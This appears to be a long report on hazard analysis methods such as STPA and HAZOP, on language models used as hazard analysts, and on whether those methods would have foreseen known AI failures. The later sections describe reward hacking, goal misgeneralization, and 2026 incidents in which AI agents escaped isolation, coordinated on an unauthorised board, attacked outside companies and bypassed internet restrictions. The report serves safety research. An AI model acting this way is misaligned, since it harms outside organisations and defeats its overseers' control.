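The students' results appear to contradict the claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of types of requirement found with each method by the number found with all the methods combined. STPA averaged 70 per cent, so the students using it missed about three in ten of the types found with at least one method. Supporters of STPA can fairly reply that the students were beginners and had two hours. But no experiment could count against the claim if supporters attribute every miss to the analyst and every discovery to the method.

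It also matters who ran the evaluations. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake system and identified hazards that the recommended safety process for civil aircraft had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Thomas collected the 14 projects that support the newer way of writing loss scenarios. The Stuttgart experiment came from outside MIT, but members of the researchers' own group tried out its design. They knew STPA well, and one of them was developing STPA software.

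A method's developers can evaluate it honestly, and they probably apply it better than anyone else, but small choices can favour the newer method. If the STPA team has read the older analysis, it starts with a list of findings that it will almost certainly include. It may also spend more time on the work. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's criteria for the wheel brake comparison include goals, results and the treatment of people and software, but not hours of work.

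The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, also sponsored a comparison of STPA, HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and one other method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. Its conclusion was that no single method could deal with all the hazards. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. This is only weak evidence against Leveson and Thomas, because a method can find every hazard and still be a poor way to rank them.

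STPA probably helps analysts find more problems in software and in the interactions between parts, but the evidence does not justify discarding a HAZOP just because an STPA team later examined the same system.

### Google's experience

The Google pilot that Mylius cites, by Falzone and Thomas, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Falzone and Thomas write that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time means half-time, that is about five weeks of one engineer's work per incident, which would be a small amount of work for a company of Google's size.

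The estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the analysis had been done. An engineer who finds a defect early still has to persuade someone to fix it, and people who already know about an incident may overestimate how clearly the analysis would have pointed to it.

The later article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) reports hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took "engineer-weeks". One example involves a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low. It calculated a smaller quota and held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

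An analyst using STPA would ask when reducing a quota is unsafe and how the program gets information about what a service needs. Falzone and Sloss say that engineers had given a lot of attention to the quota calculation and understood the incoming data less well. They do not say whether they analyzed the program before the outage, so the case is better evidence that STPA can explain an incident than that it can predict one.

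In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) describe a flaw that Google engineers fixed before it caused an incident. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from an outside provider. A program compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the differences to the map. If a closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison would show no difference because the road was on both lists, so the program would never send the closure again. Drivers would continue to see the road as open even though every part of the system had worked as designed. Klein and colleagues estimate that dealing with the flaw early took 26 engineer-hours, compared with months if it had been discovered in use.

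This is stronger evidence because the engineers had no earlier incident to guide them. But it is a single example, chosen by people who were teaching the method, and nobody gave the same design to a second team. A careful engineer in an ordinary design review might have asked what happens when an update gets lost. Neither the article nor the slides report how many incidents happened after an STPA study had missed their causes, which would be the most useful figure for judging the method's gaps.

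### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works roughly for estimating the number of hazards.

Suppose the payroll company gives the same documents to two teams that don't talk to each other. Team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 50, with 20 in common. Team A therefore found 20 of team B's 50, or 40 per cent. If team A also found 40 per cent of all the hazards there are, then its 40 hazards are 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 100. In general, if *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number in common:

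estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m* = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different hazards, so they missed an estimated 30. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 76 to 121 for the total, which means the teams missed about 6 to 51.

Potts and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for the clinic, with a small correction for short lists, and put the total at 190 risks. Together the two groups had listed about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither found. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Potts and colleagues counted a partial match as half a match. Ignoring partial matches would raise the total to about 260, and counting them as full matches would lower it to about 150. When two of the researchers first matched the lists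 separately, they agreed only moderately.

The method assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. In practice, some hazards are easier to think of than others, and both teams find those. The table below gives an invented case with the same totals as before.

| | Hazards that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
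| Easy to think of | 40 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard to think of | 160 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The company sees only the bottom row without its first number, so it still estimates 100 hazards. There are actually 200, and the teams have missed 130. A blind spot that both teams share has a more extreme effect, because a hazard that neither team could find changes none of the three figures in the formula. At the clinic, needle handling and communication with family doctors were blind spots of this kind. Two teams from the payroll company would probably trust the same description of the orchestrator and remember the same news stories about AI agents.

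The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different specialisms. A team of security engineers and a team of payroll specialists may have few findings in common even though together they cover most of the hazards. The company should therefore mix the specialisms in both teams. With similar teams, the true total is probably larger than the estimate, so the company has good reason to keep looking if the estimated number of undiscovered hazards is large, and shouldn't stop just because it is small.

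The company could do this by having a second team examine only the commands that the model sends to the workspace, instead of repeating the whole study. Most of the severe losses would begin with those commands.

### Branches that nobody missed

A reader of a finished worksheet might hope to notice any important omission. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people do, using a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems" (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Some students saw the full diagram, while others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. All of them estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their diagram.

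The students with the full diagram put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Students with one of the shortened versions should have put 46.8 per cent there to account for the missing branches, but they put only about twice the original figure. They assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram judged starting failures less likely overall.

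The payroll company's HAZOP worksheet has 120 completed rows but none for the orchestrator itself. A manager who saw every guideword applied to every flow would probably conclude that the team had covered the system. Adding a final row for "other hazards" would help little, since the students also had such a row.

The experiment differs somewhat from a hazard review. The participants estimated proportions, and they might have done better if someone had asked them to name what was missing. But a manager who signs off a worksheet usually reads what is there and forms an impression, as the students did.

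The team's confidence is also a weak check. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

### Comparisons on AI systems

None of these comparisons involved an AI system. The clinic, the train doors and Google's road closures all depend on procedures or programs that people wrote.

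Mylius's STPA study of an AI research agent also did not compare methods. Mylius began with 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and looked for their causes. In one unsafe control action, the agent uses stored files to carry information past a reset of its memory, much as the bug-fixing agent might use its notes. A second team would have to brainstorm about the same agent without STPA to find out whether a less structured analysis would have missed such causes.

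A company or university could run such a test cheaply. Two or more teams per method could spend equal time on the same agent, using documents from before its release. The organisers would compare the teams' lists with each other and then with a log of what went wrong in the agent's first year of use. Until someone does this, the overlap of less than half at the clinic is a guess at what to expect for an AI agent. The agent's overlap may be lower, since pharmacists have far more experience of warfarin clinics than anyone has of AI agents.

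### How a reviewer can judge a study

People who approve hazard studies usually cannot repeat them. The US nuclear regulator treats reviewing as a separate task. *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, from its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, concentrates on how to evaluate a company's analysis rather than how to perform one.

The missing-branch experiment suggests that a reviewer should start by listing ten hazards before opening the worksheet, because reading it makes it much harder to think of hazards it omits. If several of the ten are missing from the worksheet and nobody can explain why, the study needs more work.

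The worksheet and the minutes then offer some further signs.

- Some findings surprised the people who built the system and led them to change the design. If every action is "remind reviewers to be careful", the team probably wrote down what the company was doing already.
- The rows name particular files, commands and people. "The model produces incorrect output" would fit any AI system and gives an engineer nothing to change.
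- The minutes list the subjects that the team put aside and who took them over. At the clinic, patients' understanding of their treatment was lost at this point.
- The team compared its list with past incidents, complaints and near misses, and explained any that it had failed to anticipate.
- The time spent is believable. A team that completed 120 rows in an hour gave each one 30 seconds.
- New hazards had become rare by the end. Nine of the ten participants at the clinic thought the process needed more time, so a session that ends on schedule may have ended too early.
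- A second team or method covered at least the most dangerous part. Many honest studies lack this. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used a single method and only 12 used two.

A company that knows what reviewers look for can write a worksheet to match, but the work that should have followed is harder to fake. The reviewer can pick three actions marked as complete and ask the engineers responsible to demonstrate them, for example by trying to submit a repair with a deleted test. The reviewer can also ask a participant, without the leader present, which hazard the team argued about most, because someone who took part in a real study will usually remember one.

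## Using language models as analysts

Many hazard studies lack a second team, probably because one would double the staff time. A language model can write a second list of hazards in minutes for a few dollars, and researchers have tested models in this role since 2023. The payroll company could ask a model to draft the rows its own team had no time for, but it would need to know how many of those rows to trust.

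### How people and models divide the work

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. In 38 of them, researchers mainly used prompting, describing a system in words and asking the model for the system's hazards, failure modes or unsafe commands. In another 15, a program first searched documents such as standards and failure reports, then gave the model the relevant passages. Some researchers also use a model to look for weaknesses in a finished safety argument.

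According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a single request such as "list hazards" works poorly because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Most researchers therefore give the model only some of the steps. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), engineers name the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model then proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer dismisses the wrong ones and adds others. The tables grow fastest in the steps given to the model. If each entry leads to four in the next step, 20 control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

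A model may also skip parts of a long table. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with an ordinary program that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason none applies. For the bug-fixing agent, the program would create the same 20 cells that the payroll team filled in by hand. The table would also have the same gap, because nobody put "write a note" on the list of commands.

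### From stakeholders to safeguards

To analyse the walking-trail recommender, Hong and colleagues used the model GPT-4o at nearly every stage of a modified STPA. The recommender runs inside ChatGPT and looks up trails on a website. It had almost no safeguards beyond its written instructions, so the researchers used the analysis to design some:

1. The model listed 20 kinds of people and organisations that the recommender could affect, including local businesses.
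2. It suggested what each of them values and turned the values into 145 losses.
3. It proposed conditions that could lead to each loss, then helped merge the resulting 1,159 hazards into 50, while people decided how broad each hazard should be.
4. It suggested 10 to 15 possible safeguards per hazard, and the researchers chose and combined some of them for three hazards.
5. The researchers drew a control structure with the new safeguards, and the model looked for ways each command could go wrong.

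One of the safeguards Hong and colleagues chose was a dashboard for monitoring the recommender. The last step showed, before anyone had built the system, that nothing in their design ensured that an operator would check the dashboard, or keep checking it after many false alarms. They responded by adding automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones and a monthly meeting with the operator.

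Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, surprised the researchers. Others added little, such as "system does not support user customization", which hardly differs from the loss it leads to, "lack of personalization". One suggested safeguard, connecting users' social media accounts to improve the recommendations, would itself create a privacy hazard.

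Hong and colleagues did not measure how many of the hazards were correct or how many the model missed. They warn that the analysis quickly became unmanageable.

### How many entries were right

The earliest results are now mainly of historical interest. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. The study appeared in *Machine Learning with Applications* in 2025, but the model dates from 2023. It compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries when asked for the whole analysis at once, but found all of them and more when asked for one step at a time. It did best when experts checked and reworked each answer before the next request.

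Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT alone is inadequate but that people working with it may outperform experts alone. However, the experts who checked its answers added their own knowledge, and no comparable group spent the same time without ChatGPT. People working with ChatGPT may have done better partly because they put in more work.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A prompt that yields a higher proportion of correct answers may therefore miss more unsafe control actions. Two independent teams of experts validated these results.

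Raeisdanaei and colleagues report better results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could also take the control diagram as input. Of the unsafe control actions it listed, 78 per cent were correct and useful, 12 per cent were correct but useless, and 10 per cent were wrong. The systems it analysed came from Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook, which has been public since 2018. The handbook's answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do on a new system.

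The results for HAZOP were much worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were semantically valid. Similarity scores can miss serious errors because "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" share most of their words. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and suggested few other kinds.

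| Study | Entries | Basis for judgement | Useful or valid | Wrong, useless or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | Unsafe control actions | Requirements engineer | 78% | 10% wrong, 12% useless |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | Loss scenarios | Requirements engineer | 98% | 2% |
| Lee and colleagues | HAZOP scenarios | Experts' worksheet | 19–37% | 63–81% not valid |
| Hong and colleagues | Hazards | Researchers, when merging | Not measured | About 96% merged into other entries |

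The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and standards differed. The models in the HAZOP study had to do the whole analysis from a diagram, whereas GPT-4o started its STPA work with losses, hazards and a control structure that people had prepared. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) also tested ChatGPT and Gemini working alone, and found that both failed to use systems thinking or to follow up on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness for STPA work because each step depends on the one before.

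Commercial tools had made little use of language models by 2024. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 products through demonstrations and conversations with suppliers. Ten offered templates, six added libraries of guidewords and typical causes, and two used AI. Only one of those two, HAZOP AI, relied on a language model. More than 150 people signed up for trials, but users complained of tedious typing to describe their equipment, invented details, and poor accuracy on processes unlike the supplied examples. The supplier stopped developing HAZOP AI. According to The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, a week of adjusting the prompts had greatly improved the results, but the model's output still occasionally included failures that were not credible.

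### STPA applied to the analysing tool

A program that helps with hazard analysis can itself contribute to an accident if engineers rely on a bad result. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to their own tool. Its controllers are the language model, a set of automatic checks, a program that compares answers from several models, a gate that blocks unfinished reports, and the engineer on call. The analysis found hazards such as these:

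- Nobody logs a request to the model, so a reviewer cannot trace an entry to its origin.
- The record attributes a result to the wrong version of the model.
- Someone changes the tool's standing instructions between two runs.
- The comparison program reports total disagreement because two models gave the same items different names.
- The tool emails a report that still contains errors.
- Someone tampers with the system description and so steers the analysis.

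The last hazard would matter to the payroll company if the company gave the analysing model customers' tickets or the bug-fixing agent's notes. A stranger's hidden instructions could then affect the hazard study as well as the repair.

Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 principles from this analysis. Eight cover how to run the tool, such as by logging every request, recording the model version and treating outside text as untrusted. The other 21 cover the content of an analysis. For example, the model should consider all four types of unsafe action, write testable constraints, avoid inventing safety standards and note possible omissions.

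### What the validation shows

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the principles follow from the tool's design by having models analyse a description of the tool, then searching the results for keywords linked to each principle. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 together matched 18 of the 21 principles on content and all eight on running the tool. GPT-4o and its smaller version matched 12 of the principles on content and three of those on running the tool.

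But the models had all 29 principles in their instructions during these runs, so they may have been applying what they had just read. The same instructions produced almost no matches to the eight principles when models analysed a car's emergency brake, so the models were not simply repeating the list. GPT-4o and its smaller version also matched six of the eight without the principles in their instructions. This is better evidence that a model can find these hazards unaided, but the description already mentioned some of the relevant features, such as the log of requests.

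Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 also matched all eight on a second tool, whose description mentioned neither logging nor model versions. Their instructions again included the principles, so repeating the run without the principles would be a fairer test.

Another experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe action. Adding the 21 principles on content raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The eight principles on running the tool made no measurable difference. Tetteh and colleagues expected this because those principles mostly concern records and approvals.

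This is good evidence that explicit instructions make a model's answers more careful and complete in form, but it does not show that the model finds the right hazards. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineer independently scored the analyses or the answers. Five models given the same instructions averaged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, and nobody established whether the longest lists contained more real hazards.

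### Do cheaper tables find more hazards?

The main argument for using models is that they save staff time. The payroll company's fullest HAZOP table would have 385 rows and take seven people about 32 hours, or roughly 225 hours of staff time. If a model drafted the table and one engineer spent three minutes reviewing each row, the review would take 19 hours. The company could then include the guidewords that its team left out to save time, such as "before".

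Those 19 hours buy less than the original 225, because one engineer lacks the knowledge of the other six people. The saving also depends on how many rows are useful. If reviewing a row takes *r* minutes and a share *v* of the rows is useful, then:

review time per useful row = *r* / *v*

If a reviewer spends three minutes screening each row, finding one useful row takes about four minutes on average when 78 per cent of rows are useful and 16 minutes when 19 per cent are. Tired reviewers may also start accepting plausible rows without checking them, and screening cannot add a hazard that the model never listed.

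Supporters also note that a model is trained on far more text than any team has read. Qi and colleagues expect it to help most with well-documented risks that a particular team has overlooked. It should be able to identify any risk described in the published literature on coding agents, including deleted tests. They leave risks that are new and specific to one system to human analysts. Customer records in the payroll agent's notes file may be such a risk, although a model given the full design documents might also find it.

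Critics argue that several models may miss the same hazards because they learned from much the same text. Comparing their lists would not reveal hazards they all missed, just as capture-recapture would not reveal hazards that two human teams both missed. The overlap between lists is also difficult to count. Tetteh and colleagues found that, for most kinds of entry, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when they matched entries by their words than when they used a program that compares meanings.

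The critics' concern is greater when the system under study is also a language model, because the analyst and the agent may share mistaken assumptions. But Rajan's audit of practice tasks showed that a language model can be good at finding patches that cheat a test. Rajan could check each patch by running it, but a hazard such as "the reviewer becomes complacent" can't be checked that way. The company should therefore use models most freely for hazards that a quick test can confirm.

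### Rechecking after each retraining

A model could redo the whole table every month, which no human team would do. But if the company retrains the bug-fixing agent without changing its diagram or design intent, the analysing model receives the same description as before. The new table may still look different. In three runs on an unchanged description, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 253 unsafe control actions, with a standard deviation of about 17. The company could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the retraining.

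Rechecking makes more sense if the company also supplies evidence of what changed, such as new test results and a sample of the agent's recent sessions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for medical devices. For example, if engineers changed the timing of an infusion pump's blockage alarm, a program would retrieve the linked hazards, tests and complaints. The model would then propose updates to the analysis, and an expert would accept or reject each one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested the arrangement, and they note that most existing studies used a fixed system description.

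### What an independent test would compare

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate such tools. Researchers would use unpublished or newly built systems, so that a model is less likely to have seen the answers. They would compare a model with only a prompt, a model that can search the device's documents, and the full setup with checks and expert review. The measures include the share of the experts' hazards that each version finds, the shares of its entries that are wrong, repeated or unsupported, and the time people spend reviewing them. Listing more hazards would not be enough for a tool to count as a success.

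All three versions use a language model, so the test would not show whether the model adds anything to a good team. An independent test should include teams that work the same number of staff hours without one. In Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), *AI-assisted HAZOP*, system experts reviewed a model's analysis of a portable water production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The car diagrams with missing branches suggest that such a review is better at catching wrong entries than missing ones, so the experts should write their own lists before reading the model's analysis.

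For the bug-fixing agent, the organisers could give a language model to some teams but not others, and also run models from several companies on their own. They would rewrite all the entries in one style, so that judges could not tell which came from a model, and add a few false entries to test whether the judges were checking properly. The judges would count the valid hazards that only the teams with a model found, and those that only the teams without one found. If the teams without a model found many hazards that the others missed, the teams with a model might be relying on its list instead of looking for themselves.

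## Whether the methods would have foreseen known AI failures

The publication dates of arguments and experiments on reward exploitation and goal misgeneralization show whether anyone described these failures before observing them. The papers also show how precise the descriptions were and whether HAZOP or STPA contributed to them. Three incidents from 2026 allow a second check, because analysts had adapted STPA to AI systems by then.

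### Reward exploitation: seen first, explained later

Programs exploited their scoring rules before anyone had explained in general terms why this happens. In evolutionary computing, a program creates many variants of a design, scores them and copies the best ones with small random changes. Researchers once used this approach to design a circuit that would keep time, but the process produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites this case, along with learning agents that won video games by exploiting glitches.

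Most such cases never appeared in a journal. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), researchers usually treated them as a nuisance, fixed the bug and passed the story on by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 accounts. Because they asked for surprises, the collection cannot show how often designers foresaw an exploit and prevented it.

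Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures were more than separate mistakes by individual designers. They listed six general causes.

| Cause | Example from the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| The agent sees only part of what matters | A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| A complex system contains more bugs to exploit | An agent could run its own code from inside a Super Mario game |
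| A neural network computes the reward | The network gives very high scores to certain odd inputs |
| A measure stops tracking success once an agent pursues it | A robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain |
| Part of the score reinforces itself | Popular advertisements appear in larger type and so attract more clicks |
| Some physical device has to compute the reward | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score |

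They also expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, which is consistent with that prediction. But the prediction was about AI systems in general, so a developer could not have used it to identify which reward had a gap or how an agent would exploit it.

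OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the team assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

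Dario Amodei co-wrote both this post and the general paper, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI does not say when it ran the experiment, so this may have been before the paper appeared. Even so, people who were thinking hard about reward exploitation did not check this game for it.

This is a reasonable argument for using a fixed procedure. In a HAZOP, the team would have written "finish the race quickly" as the design intent and applied the guide word "other than" to the score. They would have needed to notice only that points came from hitting targets and that the targets reappeared, without having to imagine the lagoon. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth one point each. A boat that hits each target once and finishes scores 20 points, while a boat circling three targets passes that score on its seventh lap, with 21.

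DeepMind (2020) later classed the boat's points as an example of reward shaping. Added rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, each position has a value and the agent gains or loses the difference in value when it moves, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing from the loop. A HAZOP leader could ask of any reward whether the agent can get back to where it started with more points than before.

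For a harmless video game, training the agent and watching it takes less work than holding a hazard study meeting, so a study is more useful when the first run could do damage.

By 2017, researchers could predict specific exploits in tasks they had built for the purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents small test worlds, some of which have both a reward that the agent sees and a separate measure of its actual performance. Two standard learning agents earned high reward but did badly on the separate measure, which the paper calls "to be expected". But the designers had created that gap deliberately, and finding an unintended one is harder. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) notes that there had been little systematic work on when reward hacking occurs or how to detect it early. That study also built its own nine faulty rewards, for tasks such as traffic control and blood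 sugar monitoring.

### Goal misgeneralization: argued first, demonstrated later

A detailed argument that goal misgeneralization could happen came before the experiments on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects.

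The payroll company's list of rival aims rests on the same reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues added a subtler example in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, so its timing shows that it is for the light and not the button press. But an agent that aims to press buttons behaves identically to one that aims to produce light, so training can't distinguish them because it selects for behaviour.

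Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on *mesa-optimizers*, learned models that themselves search possible plans for the one that best meets an objective. They expected these mostly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and did not estimate the probability that an agent would learn the wrong aim.

The first demonstrations came two years later, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the coin game, the researchers tried two earlier proposals. Hubinger had suggested a maze with cheese always in the same corner in 2020. Matthew Barnett had described, in a 2019 post, a maze in which the agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the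 last chest, although half of them were useless.

In a further experiment, which closely resembled the red-doors example, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. The 2019 argument had left open whether an agent would follow colour or shape.

In the coin game, the agent's two networks also apparently learned different wrong aims, a detail the argument had not specified. One network chose actions and the other estimated future reward. The second network gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, which suggests it had learned "reach the wall". When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got there, so the network choosing actions had apparently learned "go right".

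*Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind, describes a failure that nobody had designed. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a program that already knew the order. When the DeepMind researchers replaced this guide with one that took a bad route, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points. The paper acknowledges that many of its other examples were deliberate demonstrations, and that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal an agent will learn.

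Careful reasoning about training thus identified the effect before experiments showed it, with some qualifications. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned partly from first principles and partly from experience, comparing the problem to the known failure of machine learning models on unfamiliar data. The effect also appeared in much simpler agents than the ones they had in mind, and the 2021 experiments did not show that those agents searched through plans.

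### What part the methods played

None of these arguments uses guidewords or a control diagram. Amodei and colleagues worked from observed cases and earlier theory, while Hubinger and colleagues asked what the training data did not determine. A HAZOP or STPA team could have asked the same question, and the payroll company's team did when it examined the training process. But that example is invented, and the question the team was given is a reworded version of the red-door argument.

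The successful predictions also need to be compared with the unsuccessful ones. Hubinger and colleagues describe several other ways for a system to look well behaved in training. In one, a cleaning robot's goal is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists, and it cleans well only because its world model wrongly treats removed dirt as no longer existing. Nobody seems to have counted how many such descriptions later matched a real case. Without that count, two correct arguments are weak evidence of how often this kind of reasoning works.

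### Prompts that already contain the answer

Lehman and colleagues warn about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The warning applies to any claim that a HAZOP would have caught the circling boat, because anyone making that claim already knows about the lagoon.

Prompt lists can hide the same bias. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, repeats the five problems from the 2016 paper, including reward hacking. The prompt table by Barrett and colleagues includes goal misgeneralization. A team using either list will probably find the failures on it, as with the cast-iron pumps in the Ministry of Defence's fuel example. The lists help analysts who do not know the research, but finding a listed failure is not evidence that the method can find a new type.

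One solution is to record when each prompt was written and count only failures first described after that date. A prompt written in 2021 would not count as foreseeing a failure described in 2016. Barrett and colleagues published their list in December 2025, so anything it helps analysts find in the events of 2026 can count, provided that the analysts have not already heard about those events.

### Three incidents in 2026

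In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

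On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet restriction during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

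### Which assumptions a study would have questioned

A boundary failed in all three incidents, and any of the three methods would probably have led a team to ask about it. In a what-if session, "wrong place" suggests a command that reaches a real company. In a HAZOP, applying "more" to the agents' reach gives the same deviation, and applying "other than" to the test's settings gives a misconfigured test. A team that accepted only verified limits would then have asked who had tried to get past the boundary and when.

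Asking what could go wrong does not guarantee a useful answer. OpenAI knew by September that isolation could fail, and an agent still got past a restriction. The difficulty by then was building a restriction that worked, and hazard identification cannot replace that work.

A team using STPA would also ask about feedback, including who finds out if an agent reaches an outside computer, and how soon. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. A team drawing the control structure would have had to include an arrow from the outside world back to the people running the test, and might have noticed that nothing carried that information.

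The scoring program is a harder case. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent might tamper with whatever computes its reward, and suggested isolating the agent from it. A HAZOP team could have reached a similar point by applying "as well as" to the information the agents receive, since the agents might also learn how the scoring works. But under "consequence" the team might well have written "the scores are too high". Bengio and colleagues, listing the year's main developments in February 2026, likewise concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected. A team that expects only misleading scores may give the row a low priority, although the same deviation can lead to an attack on another company.

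### Many agents and one diagram

A basic STPA diagram shows only designed channels, so it would have omitted the agents' message board, which nobody had designed as a channel. If a team had drawn one agent to represent all 1,200 copies, the diagram would have had no arrow between copies for the team to examine.

It would also have misjudged how many agents would attack. Suppose each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company. The team would expect one or two attackers among 1,200 agents and consider 700 practically impossible. But agents that read each other's messages do not act independently, so the team cannot multiply the risk from one agent working alone by the number of agents.

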